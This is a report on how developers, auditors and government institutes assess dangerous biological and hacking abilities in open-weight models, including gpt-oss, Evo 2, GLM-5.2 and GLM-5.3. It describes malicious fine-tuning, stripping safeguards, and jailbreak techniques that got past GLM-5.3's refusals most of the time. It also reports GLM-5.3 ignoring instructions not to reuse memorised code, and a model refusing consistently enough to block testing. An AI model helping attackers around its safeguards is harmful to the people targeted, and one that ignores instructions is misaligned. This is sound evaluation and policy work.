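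This is why METR wanted published criteria. OpenAI first replied that it decides through a "holistic process" that weighs test results, threat models, safeguards and other evidence. When METR raised the matter again after the paper appeared, OpenAI said it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biological and chemical capability. It did not disclose the thresholds, the reasons for them, or how it had registered them.

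Researchers pre-register a criterion by recording it before they see the results, so that they cannot change it afterwards to fit them. An internal record may help a company stick to its own criterion, but it doesn't protect outsiders unless someone independent can inspect it. Ideally, METR would like developers to publish thresholds and keep them the same across models. It accepts that new tests make this difficult, and suggests as a compromise that developers update their thresholds and show them to the public or to outside reviewers before testing begins.

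A company can publish a numerical threshold and still explain why it departed from it in a particular case. It may need to do so when a test is faulty. The early fault in ProtocolQA might have pushed a model over a threshold it had not really reached, and a different fault could keep a dangerous model below one. Without a published threshold, readers of OpenAI's report can check that the fine-tuned gpt-oss scored below o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that this puts it below High.

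Whether a model counts as "expert level" also depends on which expert score it is compared with. On the tacit-knowledge test, every model scored higher than an expert at the 80th percentile, who scored 63%, but none exceeded the 80% that the experts reached when OpenAI took their most common answer to each question. METR asked which of the available standards a model would have to exceed.

### Attackers and methods outside the experiment

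The experiment measured test scores, whereas OpenAI defines High biological capability by how much a model helps novices. No novices used the fine-tuned gpt-oss in a trial, so inferring its effect on them from the scores remains a judgement. OpenAI's finding also covers chemical risk, although the four main tests and SecureBio's additions were all about biology.

Even within biology and hacking, Wallace and colleagues list several reasons why a real attacker might do better than they did. Their specialised training data were fairly small and missed some relevant skills. The data included plenty of cryptography problems, for example, but no previously unknown weaknesses in real software. They also used simple agent software, although other researchers had improved results by having one agent delegate work to other agents. They tried to compensate in the hacking tests with different training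 and selection methods, but none added more than four percentage points.

An attacker could also have more money than the millions of dollars that Wallace and colleagues assumed. METR notes that OpenAI did not ask it to consider anyone with greater resources. A government could spend more, but an organisation that can afford to train its own advanced model has less need of OpenAI's. The omission therefore matters most for groups that could pay for far more additional training than OpenAI assumed but could not build a comparable model themselves.

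METR gives a more troubling example, in which a biology start-up might retrain gpt-oss extensively for its own legitimate work and then publish the new weights for others to build on. The start-up would not need to intend any harm, and the eventual attacker would need neither the money nor the expertise that the retraining required. OpenAI excluded this case from its threat model. A developer can reasonably say that it cannot test every product somebody might build from its model, but its conclusion then applies only to attackers who do their own training, not to everything that might follow from the release.

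Another limit of the tests is that the researchers could use only the training methods OpenAI had in 2025. Most of the failures in the hacking tests came from general weaknesses. The model wasted time on slow commands, misused its tools, and gave up on promising approaches too early. Companies work hard to correct these faults in ordinary assistants, and a later method that succeeded could also make gpt-oss better at hacking without any training in hacking.

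Attackers might by then prefer a newer and stronger model, so this matters less for gpt-oss than for a model that is well ahead of other open models at release. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may eventually reach High capability if progress continues at a similar pace, and say safe releases will then require new methods.

Specialists now broadly agree that developers should test fine-tuned versions before release, but not on how much testing is enough. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) says that a worst-case assessment of an open-weight model has to include malicious fine-tuning, but that it is unclear how to rigorously estimate what a model will do under realistic tampering attempts. OpenAI showed that one well-equipped team failed, despite a serious effort, to push gpt-oss past o3 on most tests. That is strong evidence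 about what attackers of similar or lesser ability could achieve in 2025, but much weaker evidence about the most that any attacker could achieve.

### Evo 2 and knowledge left out of training

Some developers leave hazardous material out of a model's original training to make fine-tuning less useful to attackers. OpenAI partly did this with gpt-oss, filtering out harmful biological content and roughly halving several other biological collections. This seems to have had little effect. Wallace and colleagues compared the model with o4-mini, whose biological data had not been reduced in this way, and found that gpt-oss's biology scores were about what its general ability would predict. They took this as a hint that an attacker would gain little by restoring the material, but they did not test this, and they list the omission among the reasons they may have underestimated the model.

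Outside researchers have tested the approach more directly on Evo 2, an open-weight model that works with genetic sequences instead of text. Its developers left viruses that infect humans, animals and other complex organisms out of its training data. They then reported that the model was poor at predicting how mutations affect human viruses, and offered this as evidence that it had learned little about them. As in the early tests of language models, they got this result by testing the version they released.

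In *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, Wei, Che and colleagues (2025) asked how much of the ability lost to data filtering an attacker could recover. The researchers came from Scale AI, SecureBio, the Center for AI Safety and two universities, and Wei had also led the study of low-cost improvements to hacking agents. Princeton CITP's *The Limits of Data Filtering in Bio-Foundation Models* describes the work as a stress test of the filter, covering predictions of viral sequences, mutation effects and disease severity.

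The researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on some of the missing material. They also probed the original model by training a simple statistical tool to read information from its internal activity, without changing the weights. Fine-tuning quickly restored the model's ability to predict sequences from viruses closely related to those in the new training data. It worked much less well for more distant relatives, so the filter still had some effect.

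Wei and colleagues measured how closely the model's ranking of mutations by their effects matched laboratory results, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect match. Fine-tuning raised the average score from 0.03 to 0.16. Probing the model without fine-tuning reached about 0.16 on a similar dataset, which suggests that the released model already contained some of the relevant information.

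A score of 0.16 is still low, and Wei and colleagues call the correlation "modest" and the model's abilities "not readily exploitable" for harm. But a comparable model trained on unfiltered data did about equally well. On this measure, an attacker could undo most of the filter's effect, and the remaining protection came from models of this kind not yet being very good at the task.

The study covers one model and a few abilities, and its data on disease severity came from a single type of virus. Wei and colleagues object to developers relying on filtering alone, or judging it by what a model can do before anyone has tried to recover what filtering removed. They do not conclude that filtering is useless, and they cite work on language models in which its benefits survived some hostile fine-tuning.

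## Audits of the published safety reports

Several groups now review safety reports systematically. They collect what a company has published, compare it with a list of criteria and award marks. Anyone can read these reports, whereas very few outsiders could repeat OpenAI's experiment with gpt-oss.

These audits measure what developers disclose and commit to, not how dangerous their models are. A company could therefore do well after releasing a dangerous model if it documented the model carefully, and a start-up that released a harmless one without publishing any tests would get the lowest marks. Auditors can still establish whether a developer has given readers enough information to check its claim.

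### Results without explanations

In June 2025, Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch examined how OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic justified their safety claims. Stein-Perlman found that the companies rarely explained why a result indicated safety or what result would have changed their minds, especially for biological and cyber risks.

OpenAI's report on its o3 model is the most relevant example for open weights. OpenAI wrote that its models were "on the cusp" of giving novices meaningful help with known biological threats, but it did not explain how it knew that o3 had not reached that point. This was not obvious from the published scores. The model matched or beat human experts on three of the four biological tests, and it scored so high on the fourth that OpenAI thought the test would soon be unable to measure further progress.

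A few months later, OpenAI used o3 as the point of comparison for gpt-oss, so its case for releasing the open model rested partly on an unexplained rating of o3, which is closed. By then OpenAI had corrected one of the four tests, and o3 scored below the experts on the new version, which made the rating easier to defend. Readers of the original report could not have known how much might depend on that test.

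Anthropic repeatedly observed that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, a model it thought might have dangerous abilities. But a model can be weaker than a dangerous one and still be dangerous. For the same reason, Reflection AI's comparison of Beam with other open models doesn't rule out that Beam is dangerous.

Stein-Perlman wrote mainly about closed models and mentioned Llama 4 only in a footnote, noting that Meta said it had tested the model for biological and cyber risks but had not shared the results. Stein-Perlman criticized Meta in more detail for weak elicitation in its earlier cyber tests.

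*What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* covers some of the same topics more formally. Its three researchers scored the reports on o3, Claude 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, none of which has open weights, against the STREAM reporting standard. They deliberately chose companies that were already among the most open about such testing, and the companies had published their reports before the standard existed. The comparison covers only sets of chemistry and biology test questions, so it would have excluded a trial with people, such as Meta's.

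At least one company supplied some or all of the information for 16 of the 23 criteria, and none supplied any for the other seven. No company gave a sample question, described its elicitation in full, or stated concretely what results would have proved its conclusion wrong. Anthropic came closest to stating such results by publishing a threshold for each test, but it did not explain how results on several tests would combine into a higher rating.

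Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with other Gemini models, which made the improvement look modest. When the researchers added human experts' scores, the model beat the experts on three of the six tests and roughly matched them on the other three, though the experts had taken a harder version of one test. Google DeepMind may still have been right that the model was not dangerous, but readers would want to know why expert-level scores did not worry the company.

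### Promises made before the tests

Twelve companies have written safety frameworks, policies that describe how they will identify, assess and limit catastrophic risks. A company can write one before it has a particular model to defend. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored all 12 for SaferAI on 65 criteria adapted from practice in industries such as aviation and nuclear power.

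Anthropic's framework scored highest, at 34%, and the median was 18%. Cohere, which publishes the weights of its models, came last with 8%. A company that matched the best of its peers on every criterion would score 54%, so existing frameworks together already contain much of what the auditors want.

All of the companies scored below 25% on stating how much risk they would accept. Their thresholds often depended on words such as "severe" or "acceptable" with no measurable condition attached, and most companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing major steps like pausing development.

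Companies would gain less from copying each other in risk analysis and evaluation than in other areas. A company that matched the best of all 12 on every criterion would score only 39% there, compared with 75% for governance. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance practices from older industries, whereas methods for analysing AI risk are still immature. If so, some of the vagueness comes from companies not knowing how to analyse the risk, rather than from evasion.

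Vague wording also makes a developer's commitments harder to enforce. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million each time the developer violates its own framework, but what counts as a violation remains unclear, and a promise to consider something is hard to violate.

### Grades for open-weight developers

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) includes more companies that publish weights, and it also grades the testing they have done. The institute has published four editions since November 2024. For the latest, in July 2026, its staff gathered public documents and survey answers on nine companies up to 3 June, and seven outside experts graded the companies. The risk assessment grade covers tests for dangerous abilities, elicitation, trials with people, and outside scrutiny.

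The table shows five companies that have published model weights, though not necessarily those of the model that the panel assessed.

| Company and model | Risk assessment | Safety framework | Published tests for dangerous abilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Muse Spark | D+ | C− | Chemical and biological, cyber, and loss of control |
| DeepSeek, V4 | F | F | None |
| Z.ai, GLM-5 | F | D− | One cyber score, not presented as a risk assessment |
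| Alibaba, Qwen 3.5 Max | F | D− | None |
| Mistral, Mistral Large 3 | F | F | None |

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each received a C+ for risk assessment. None of the nine companies had reported a trial with human participants for the model under review or published an independent review of its own safety tests.

Meta's overall grade rose from D to D+ between the winter 2025 edition and the summer of 2026, and its rank rose from sixth to fourth. Meta had published no results for Llama 4, and its testing had improved considerably since then. For Muse Spark, Meta tested a version without trained refusals, gave it tools, and allowed up to 30 attempts at each problem in one set of hacking tests. These methods address much of the criticism Google's researchers made of Meta's cyber tests in 2024. SecureBio, Irregular and other outside groups also took part in the safety work. The panel's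 main criticism of the tests was that Meta had left out manipulation.

The most important result for an open release is Meta's own rating of Muse Spark. Without safeguards, the model reached Meta's "high risk" threshold for chemical and biological weapons, because Meta could not rule out a substantial contribution to one of its threat scenarios. With safeguards, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower". That lower rating cannot be assumed to apply to published weights, because users can remove the safeguards. The panel graded Meta four months before the company released Muse Spark Open. Anyone auditing that release needs to know which safeguards Meta counted when it decided the open model met its thresholds.

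The F grades given to four companies are harder to interpret, because the institute cannot always distinguish poor testing from poor disclosure. It also warns that Chinese companies work under different rules. Binding national regulations cover other aspects of AI, so these companies may have less reason to publish voluntary commitments, but no binding national rule in China explicitly addresses the assessment of catastrophic AI risks. Z.ai, however, told the institute in its survey that it had commissioned no outside testing before release, so its problem was not only poor disclosure. SaferAI has since tested Z.ai's later GLM-5.2 directly, which is a better way to learn whether a model is dangerous than grading its documents.

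### Whether Meta had decided beforehand

When Meta released Llama 3.1, Mowshowitz made the more serious charge that there was "no strong causal link" between having good reason to think the model was safe and Meta's choice to publish it. He expected Meta to keep publishing stronger models until somebody stopped it. He thought one of them would eventually be dangerous and that tests like Meta's would probably miss the danger.

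Mowshowitz based this conclusion partly on public statements by Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg. In a letter accompanying the release, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was the path forward, and in an interview he predicted that it would become the industry standard. By Mowshowitz's account, Zuckerberg said openness was good for both safety and national security, argued that China would steal closed models anyway, and did not mention catastrophic risk. Zuckerberg had earlier suggested that Meta would open some models but perhaps not others.

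These statements show a strong commitment to openness, but not that Meta had settled its conclusion before seeing the results. Zuckerberg published the letter alongside the model, after the testing, and the head of a company that was sincerely reassured by its tests might have written much the same thing. Mowshowitz allowed that the letter might be hype, since a company that has decided to release a model has little reason to express doubts until it wants to withhold one. Proof would have to come from inside Meta, such as a record that the final release decision was made before the trial or that the criteria were changed after the scores came in. Mowshowitz offered no such evidence.

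Outsiders can establish something more limited, which is that Meta's report on Llama 3 named no result that would have stopped the release. A company that had already made up its mind would leave this out, but so might a sincere company that had not thought to include it. The omission is therefore weak evidence about Meta's motives. It does limit how much anyone can learn from Meta's assurance, and Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability in the light of new evidence, shows by how much:

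odds of safety after the assurance = odds before × (chance of an assurance if the model is safe ÷ chance of an assurance if it is dangerous)

Suppose a reader thinks there is a 95% chance that a model is safe, or odds of 19 to 1. If the company would announce "low risk" whatever it found, the announcement leaves the reader at 95%. If the company would always announce "low risk" for a safe model but would withhold the announcement for four out of five dangerous models, the odds rise fivefold to 95 to 1, or about 99%. The wording could be identical in both cases, so a reader can tell them apart only by knowing what the company would have done with a worse result.

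This calculation applies only to the assurance. Published scores are separate evidence, and readers can weigh the figures from Meta's cyber trial without trusting the company's summary. Meta published no scores from its chemical and biological trial, so for that trial readers had little more than the assurance.

### Meta's rule for withholding a model

About six months after Llama 3.1, Meta (2025) published its Frontier AI Framework, the company's first. It includes an explicit rule against release, based on threat scenarios that describe how somebody might use a model to cause a catastrophe. If a model would give "significant uplift" towards carrying out a scenario, Meta rates it high risk and the instruction is "Do not release" until safeguards have reduced the risk. If a model would "uniquely enable" a scenario and Meta cannot prevent this, the company stops developing it.

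Meta has described a finding that would stop a release, but it has not said which test results would count as that finding. In a footnote, it explains that testing methods are not yet reliable enough to measure uplift with definitive numbers. Instead, experts discuss the evidence and senior managers approve the final assessment. Meta also has no fixed set of tests required for every model.

Novices in Meta's own cyber trial showed a 22% gain with Llama 3. Even if a larger trial had confirmed that gain, a reader could not tell from the framework whether Meta should have withheld the model.

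Some of the scenarios are more concrete. In one, a model finds and exploits serious flaws in popular, well-protected software, which would take expert teams a month or more. An outsider could probably recognise that ability in a published test. But the rule against release applies well before a model can do this unaided, and Meta gives no measure for this earlier stage, when a model merely helps.

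The framework also allows Meta to reconsider after a model has crossed the highest threshold. If a model appears to enable a scenario, Meta pauses development and looks for other barriers that would still prevent the catastrophe. If it finds any, it adds new scenarios to the framework and assesses the model again. This is partly reasonable, since an attack fails if any essential step fails. However, Meta could write the next test after learning what its model can do, which a rule set in advance should prevent.

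In April 2026, Meta replaced this policy with its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, which it called "more rigorous" in *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026). Meta now asks whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario, a lower bar than uniquely enabling one. It says its assessments will typically use a version of the model without safeguards. It also promises a report with each new frontier release, open or closed, giving its reasons for the decision, details of elicitation, and results for comparable models. Under the framework, changes such as moving a model from closed deployment to open release require an updated report.

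These explanations are much fuller than the ones Meta gave for Llama 3.1 or Llama 4. But Meta still has no fixed set of tests, and its Chief AI Officer both oversees the evaluations and approves deployment. A reviewer for the Future of Life Institute complained that Meta had not disclosed its thresholds, and the institute recommended that Meta make them measurable and arrange for audits.

### Criteria fixed before a trial

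Gupta and colleagues tried to supply the kind of numbers that Meta's framework lacks. They also used their large trial of a pre-release Amazon model to demonstrate a method they call the Threshold Exceedance Criteria framework. Before collecting any data, researchers using the framework decide who may take part, what kinds of attack the plans must cover, and what results would count as material uplift.

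Each decision rules out one way of explaining away an unwelcome result. For most fields, the researchers set a minimum and maximum level of education for participants, so that nobody could dismiss a successful plan as the work of an expert or blame a failure on participants who knew nothing. They also turned recurring requirements in companies' safety frameworks, such as concern about "expert-level" instruction, into measurements.

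For expert-level instruction, the researchers set the threshold at an expert rating for at least 10% of the samples that specialists judged. The specialists compared the model's teaching with that of an experienced teacher with a relevant doctorate. The model exceeded the threshold in all four domains, with figures from 19% in biology to 69% in chemistry. For another criterion, specialists estimated how often the plans would succeed, and the researchers compared these estimates with thresholds based on the record of real attempts.

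The researchers would declare uplift only if the model exceeded every criterion, including material improvement over public tools. Only the radiological results did so, and Amazon then retrained the model. A company that sets a rule in advance can therefore get a result it does not want and act on it, which is better evidence of an honest process than a series of favourable results.

Publishing the criteria also lets readers disagree with the rule without disputing the data. The Amazon model would have failed in every domain if expert-level instruction had been enough on its own to fail it. The rule instead required the model to exceed all the criteria together, which made the result of the same trial far more reassuring. An auditor should therefore check how demanding a rule is as well as when the company wrote it.

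Gupta and colleagues chose the 10% figure after discussions with specialists, so their method still relies on judgement, but the specialists made that judgement before anyone knew which answer would suit the company. A dated public copy of the criteria would let outsiders confirm this timing. The thresholds will also need revising, and the researchers expect to recalibrate them as models improve. They already describe expert-level instruction as a basic ability of such models that no longer separates one domain from another.

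### Replies to the auditors

When METR asked for clear criteria, OpenAI defended its use of a "holistic process". There is a good case for such a process, because tests can be faulty and their results can conflict. A fixed threshold can also give testers a reason to stop trying once a model is safely below it. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* accepts that companies may be justified in preferring broader judgement. It proposes that a company publish, in advance, examples of results that would indicate a higher risk than it expects. The company could still depart from these, but would have to do so openly. This seems fair, since a company that cannot name even one worrying result in advance is asking readers to trust its judgement completely.

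A more specific objection is that publishing details is dangerous. Meta withholds the individual steps of its threat scenarios and the full list of abilities each would require, to balance transparency against security. A detailed account of what a model did well could indeed help an attacker, but the auditors' requests are mostly compatible with this concern. A company can black out the sensitive parts of a sample question and show the full material to an independent expert, who then confirms publicly that the tests were sound. STREAM gives credit for such confirmation when a company has withheld details for security reasons. A company can also state the score that would stop a release without explaining how to achieve it.

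Independent confirmation would answer the objection well, but companies seldom arrange it. The Future of Life Institute assessed models from nine companies and found no published independent review of the safety tests for any of those models. METR's review of OpenAI's gpt-oss experiment shows that a company can arrange such scrutiny for an open release, although OpenAI limited the review's scope.

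Developers can also object, correctly, that the scores depend on what the auditors chose to count. Anthropic came first in both exercises, but SaferAI gave its framework 34%, while the Future of Life Institute's panel gave it a B− working from SaferAI's own list of indicators. The panel judged a later version of the framework, and percentages and letter grades are different scales, but most readers would take 34% for a failure and B− for a respectable pass. Each panel member also decided how much weight to give each indicator, and the institute keeps their individual grades confidential.

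SaferAI's researchers acknowledge that low scores may be natural because the field has had only a few years to develop its practices, while the industries they compare it with have had decades. They also score whether a company has made a commitment, not how good the commitment is or whether the company keeps it. A developer could therefore raise its score by publishing more commitments without changing how it tests its models. For these reasons, the exact scores deserve less attention than specific findings that anyone can verify, such as a company's failure to state what result would have changed its conclusion.

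From 2028, Illinois will require large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. The auditor will have access to unredacted documents and will check whether the company complied with the state's rules on safety frameworks. The audits should expose broken promises, but if a company followed a vague framework, the auditor will have to report that it complied.

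## Independent tests of open models after release

Anyone with enough computing power can download an open-weight model and test it without the developer's permission, so critics can examine a model even when its developer has published little about its risks. Z.ai had reported no results for GLM-5.2 on hacking or on how well its safeguards worked, so readers depended on outside tests for both.

### Two assessments of GLM-5.2

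SaferAI, which had earlier graded companies' safety frameworks, gave GLM-5.2 tasks in offensive hacking and in biology research that has both legitimate and harmful uses. The Next Web, citing a TechCrunch article, reported that the model was only a few months behind OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 in both subjects. GLM-5.2 refused none of the tasks, while Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the hacking test on it.

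Papadatos, of SaferAI, concluded that "the frontier of capability is not the frontier of risk". A slightly weaker model that helps everyone may be more useful to criminals than a stronger one that refuses to help them, but only if the weaker model is capable enough to help them do something dangerous.

Because Claude Opus 4.7 refused some tasks, SaferAI had no complete cyber score for it, so the claim that GLM-5.2 was a few months behind is less certain for these two models. GLM-5.2's scores are easier to interpret because refusals didn't hide what it could do.

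The American government's centre, CAISI, avoided this problem by testing versions of the leading American models with their separate filters switched off. CAISI (2026) published its assessment of GLM-5.2 on 17 July, a month after the model came out. It judged the model about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, from December 2025, and about as good at hacking as Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026.

Outside tests can also find a model weaker than its developer claimed. Z.ai had rated GLM-5.2's programming ability between Claude Opus 4.7's and Claude Opus 4.8's. CAISI found the model significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on a private software test that no model could have seen in training.

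CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2's safeguards had mixed results. CAISI sent the model 30 requests for help with hacking, openly stating a malicious or unauthorised purpose, and the model refused most of them, even when CAISI added publicly known tricks for getting past refusals. But the model never refused to build exploits when CAISI didn't state a malicious purpose, and a real attacker has no reason to state one.

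In biology, GLM-5.2 answered sensitive questions more often and in more detail than the American models did. CAISI measured whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, but didn't check whether the answers were correct, so a confident but wrong answer would have counted against the model as much as a useful one. The result therefore shows that GLM-5.2 was more willing to discuss dangerous subjects.

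### Hosted services and downloaded weights

Testers can use an open-weight model through its developer's online service or run the weights themselves. The service is cheaper and easier to use, but the developer may have added filters or may run the model with different settings. CAISI, which ran the weights itself, warned that tests through an online service could give different results, especially on safeguards.

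Filters on a hosted service can make a model look safer than the copy an attacker would download. They are less likely to make it look more dangerous, so a tester who gets no refusals on a hosted service can reasonably expect none from the downloaded weights. A low score for dangerous ability on a hosted service is much weaker evidence about the downloaded weights, because a filter may have blocked some of the answers.

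Neither approach shows what the model could do after somebody modified it. In *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues tested models from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families with and without their safeguards, measuring chemical, biological and cyber abilities. Removing the safeguards substantially increased dangerous abilities, and the increase was greater in larger models. A test that leaves the safeguards in place could therefore understate the danger most for the largest models.

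For GLM-5.2, this problem probably affects biology more than hacking. The model refused some of CAISI's biological questions but did not refuse the exploit tasks, so removing its refusals would have changed its exploit scores very little. Because CAISI left the trained refusals in place, it describes its safeguard results as a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

Further training could also add abilities that the released model lacks. OpenAI tried to measure this with gpt-oss before publishing it, but repeating that experiment on every new model would take more money and specialised data than most outside testers have.

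### How testers measure a lag in months

Because a score of 40% means little to anyone who does not know the test, government testers often look for an earlier closed model about as capable as the open one and count the months between the two releases. This gap is easy to understand, but it depends on which tasks the testers choose.

CAISI combines results from many tests with a method that psychologists developed for examinations. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each problem j a difficulty δⱼ. The chance that the model solves the problem is:

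pᵢⱼ = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

A model whose ability equals a problem's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it. CAISI finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit all the results, then converts the abilities into points so that each 400-point increase multiplies the odds of success by ten. If one model solves a problem half the time, a model 400 points higher would have 10-to-1 odds of solving it, or a 91% chance.

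The method lets CAISI compare models that did not all take the same tests, but it reduces each model to one number, which can hide uneven skills. CAISI therefore fits hacking separately from overall ability. GLM-5.2 lags by about four months in hacking and six months overall on these fits.

AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reached a similar figure with its own tests. The British institute gave models five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, ranging from ones a data analyst might manage to ones that require a decade of security experience. GLM-5.2 did about as well at every level of difficulty as the best closed models from four months earlier.

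AISI also had the models attack simulated company networks. One 32-step attack, which AISI and CAISI later used to test Kimi K3, would take a human expert about 20 hours. GLM-5.2 got as far in this attack as Claude Opus 4.5, a model almost seven months older. Combining the two results, AISI estimated that leading open models trail closed ones by four to seven months, compared with six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

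This estimate fits GLM-5.2 better than the other open model in the study, DeepSeek V4-Pro. On the short tasks, V4-Pro was five months behind. On the simulated network, it did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not among the strongest closed models even when new, so V4-Pro's lag on long attacks was more than seven months. AISI gives its network results less weight because it has fewer networks than short tasks and cannot always tell whether a model stopped because it lacked hacking skill or because it lost track of a long plan.

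Kimi K3 performed better than GLM-5.2 but still lagged far behind the most capable American models. According to NIST, the American standards institute that includes CAISI, those models reached step 28.5 of the same attack on average, while Kimi K3 reached step 17. Open models seem to catch up faster on short problems than on attacks that require many dependent steps.

Price differences may partly make up for this. AISI estimated that a full run on the network cost about $85 with Claude Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, so an attacker could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus. The extra attempts would help only with steps that V4-Pro sometimes completes.

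AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it did not adjust its tools to suit them. It also warns that the study does not support conclusions about abilities other than hacking.

Joshua Saxe, who had defended Meta's security tests of Llama 3.1, saw more danger in these models than their lag alone might suggest. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, he argues that no single task holds back most of the criminal economy, but that privately run AI agents could help it with many tasks at once. If so, criminals could gain a great deal from a model several months behind the best, and a test of whether it can complete an attack alone would miss much of that gain.

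### GLM-5.3 and the two-week delay

Z.ai handled its next model, GLM-5.3, differently. When it announced the model on 14 August 2026, it warned that GLM-5.3 was very good at finding and exploiting security flaws. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that the company would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested the model and strengthened its controls. The newsletter article *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* describes how Z.ai published scores on two hacking tests and gave vetted security partners early access. Z.ai then released the weights under the MIT licence, which permits almost any use.

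This was a clear improvement on GLM-5.2, for which Z.ai had published no such scores. Two weeks is enough time to run standard tests and warn some defenders, but very little time to correct a serious problem. Later tests found that the safeguards were still weak.

CAISI published its assessment on 17 September. The centre called GLM-5.3 the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks so far and estimated that the model was about four months behind the leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

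Anthropic followed on 29 September with results from tests on known flaws in the software that runs JavaScript in Google's Chrome browser. GLM-5.3 built complete working exploits in 50 of 410 attempts (12%). Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model that the company had restricted because of its hacking ability, did so in 56 of 410 (14%) (Blanco 2026, *GLM-5.3*). Even if every attempt were independent, the difference of 1.5 percentage points would have a margin of error of nearly five points either way, so Anthropic could not distinguish the two models on this test.

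Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview in April, four months before GLM-5.3, so GLM-5.3's result agrees with CAISI's estimate. In the summer, AISI had said that its figures could not predict whether open models would match the sudden progress of Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, but GLM-5.3 soon matched Mythos Preview at building exploits.

The security firm Irregular tested longer attacks and found a wider gap. GLM-5.3 completed 3 of 13 multi-stage scenarios at least once, the best result Irregular had recorded for an open-weight model. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra had completed 9 of 10 in a separate assessment, though the two sets were not identical. Pogorelec (2026), in *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*, notes that Irregular used the officially released weights and that the model refused nothing.

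Irregular had also tested Reflection AI's Beam, and the developer published the results in its own report. Reflection AI described Beam as "a capable assistant for standard, known-pattern exploitation". The same outside firm can therefore provide evidence before or after a release, but only evidence provided beforehand can affect the developer's decision to release the model.

### How reliable the GLM-5.3 results are

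Anthropic has a commercial interest in this subject because it sells closed models that compete with GLM-5.3, and rules against releasing such models openly would hurt its rivals more than itself. Its report, *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), found that simple techniques got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64% and 100% of the time but did not work against Claude models with safeguards, a comparison that favors Anthropic's own products.

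Three organisations other than Anthropic tested GLM-5.3 on the same public set of 41 browser flaws, so the finding about ability doesn't depend on trusting Anthropic. A Japanese news report, 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026), gives their average scores on a 16-point scale. Z.ai reported about 8.7, CAISI about 9.8 and Japan's AI Safety Institute 8.34. CAISI's figure may be higher because it counted the best of three attempts at each problem, while the Japanese institute allowed only one.

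The finding about safeguards is a less certain measure of harm. Blanco notes that Anthropic's simulation did not run any code, so it showed how readily GLM-5.3 cooperated with an attacker, not whether the attack would have worked. Neither result fully supports Anthropic's judgement that the release significantly increases what malicious actors can do. Fasano and colleagues also acknowledge that defenders can use the same abilities.

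The Japanese institute nearly reached the opposite conclusion, that GLM-5.3 was weaker than the older GLM-5.2. In the institute's first run, GLM-5.3 scored only 0.61, compared with 2.80 for GLM-5.2. The staff then read the logs and found that GLM-5.3 had submitted nothing for marking on 32 of the 41 problems.

The institute changed three settings that governed how the test software handled the model's reasoning and ran both models again. GLM-5.3's score rose to 8.34 and GLM-5.2's to 3.37. GLM-5.2's corrected score is 21.0% of the maximum, close to the 21.4% that CAISI had measured. The institute could not say how much each change had contributed.

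Without that check, an independent body with no reason to favour Z.ai would have understated the model's ability by a factor of almost 14. An independent tester using a respected test can still get a wrong result. Checking the logs and comparing the scores with other testers' figures did more to establish the model's ability than the tester's independence or the test's reputation did.

On 2 October the same institute had compared GLM-5.2 with closed models and reported that advanced exploit-building had spread to open models only to a limited extent. This was right about GLM-5.2, but Z.ai had by then already released its successor, GLM-5.3. In results the institute published on 30 October, GLM-5.3 reached the most advanced stage of exploitation on 8 of the 41 problems, compared with none for GLM-5.2 and one for Claude Opus 4.8.

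Memorisation may have inflated some of these scores, because the browser flaws were all publicly known and the models could have seen solutions during training. In a separate test, Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Memorised code contributed to about 80% of the successful runs that Irregular examined, though in some it only supported a discovery the model had already made. The model repeatedly reproduced memorised code even when Irregular told it not to. Scores on programs that a model recognises can therefore overstate how well it would find flaws in private software.

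The Japanese institute adds that its test problems involved one browser component running alone. A real browser has further layers of protection, so an exploit that works in the test would not by itself give an attacker control of someone's computer.

Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, looked for effects outside the laboratory. By 6 October, more than a month after the weights became available, Lambert saw little public evidence of any change, according to Blanco. Lambert argued that even an accidental release of Mythos would probably have led to more incidents but not a disaster. This is a fair challenge to the most alarming forecasts, but a month is a short time, and victims often cannot tell which model, if any, an attacker used. Lambert accepts that it will take years to know the effects.

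### What the lag implies for biological risk

The results on hacking also matter to an argument about biology. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger protections because it could not rule out that the model would meaningfully help people with biological weapons. In July, OpenAI took a similar precaution with its ChatGPT agent. Since then, closed developers have often said that their strongest models may have dangerous biological abilities and that they rely on safeguards to keep the risk acceptable.

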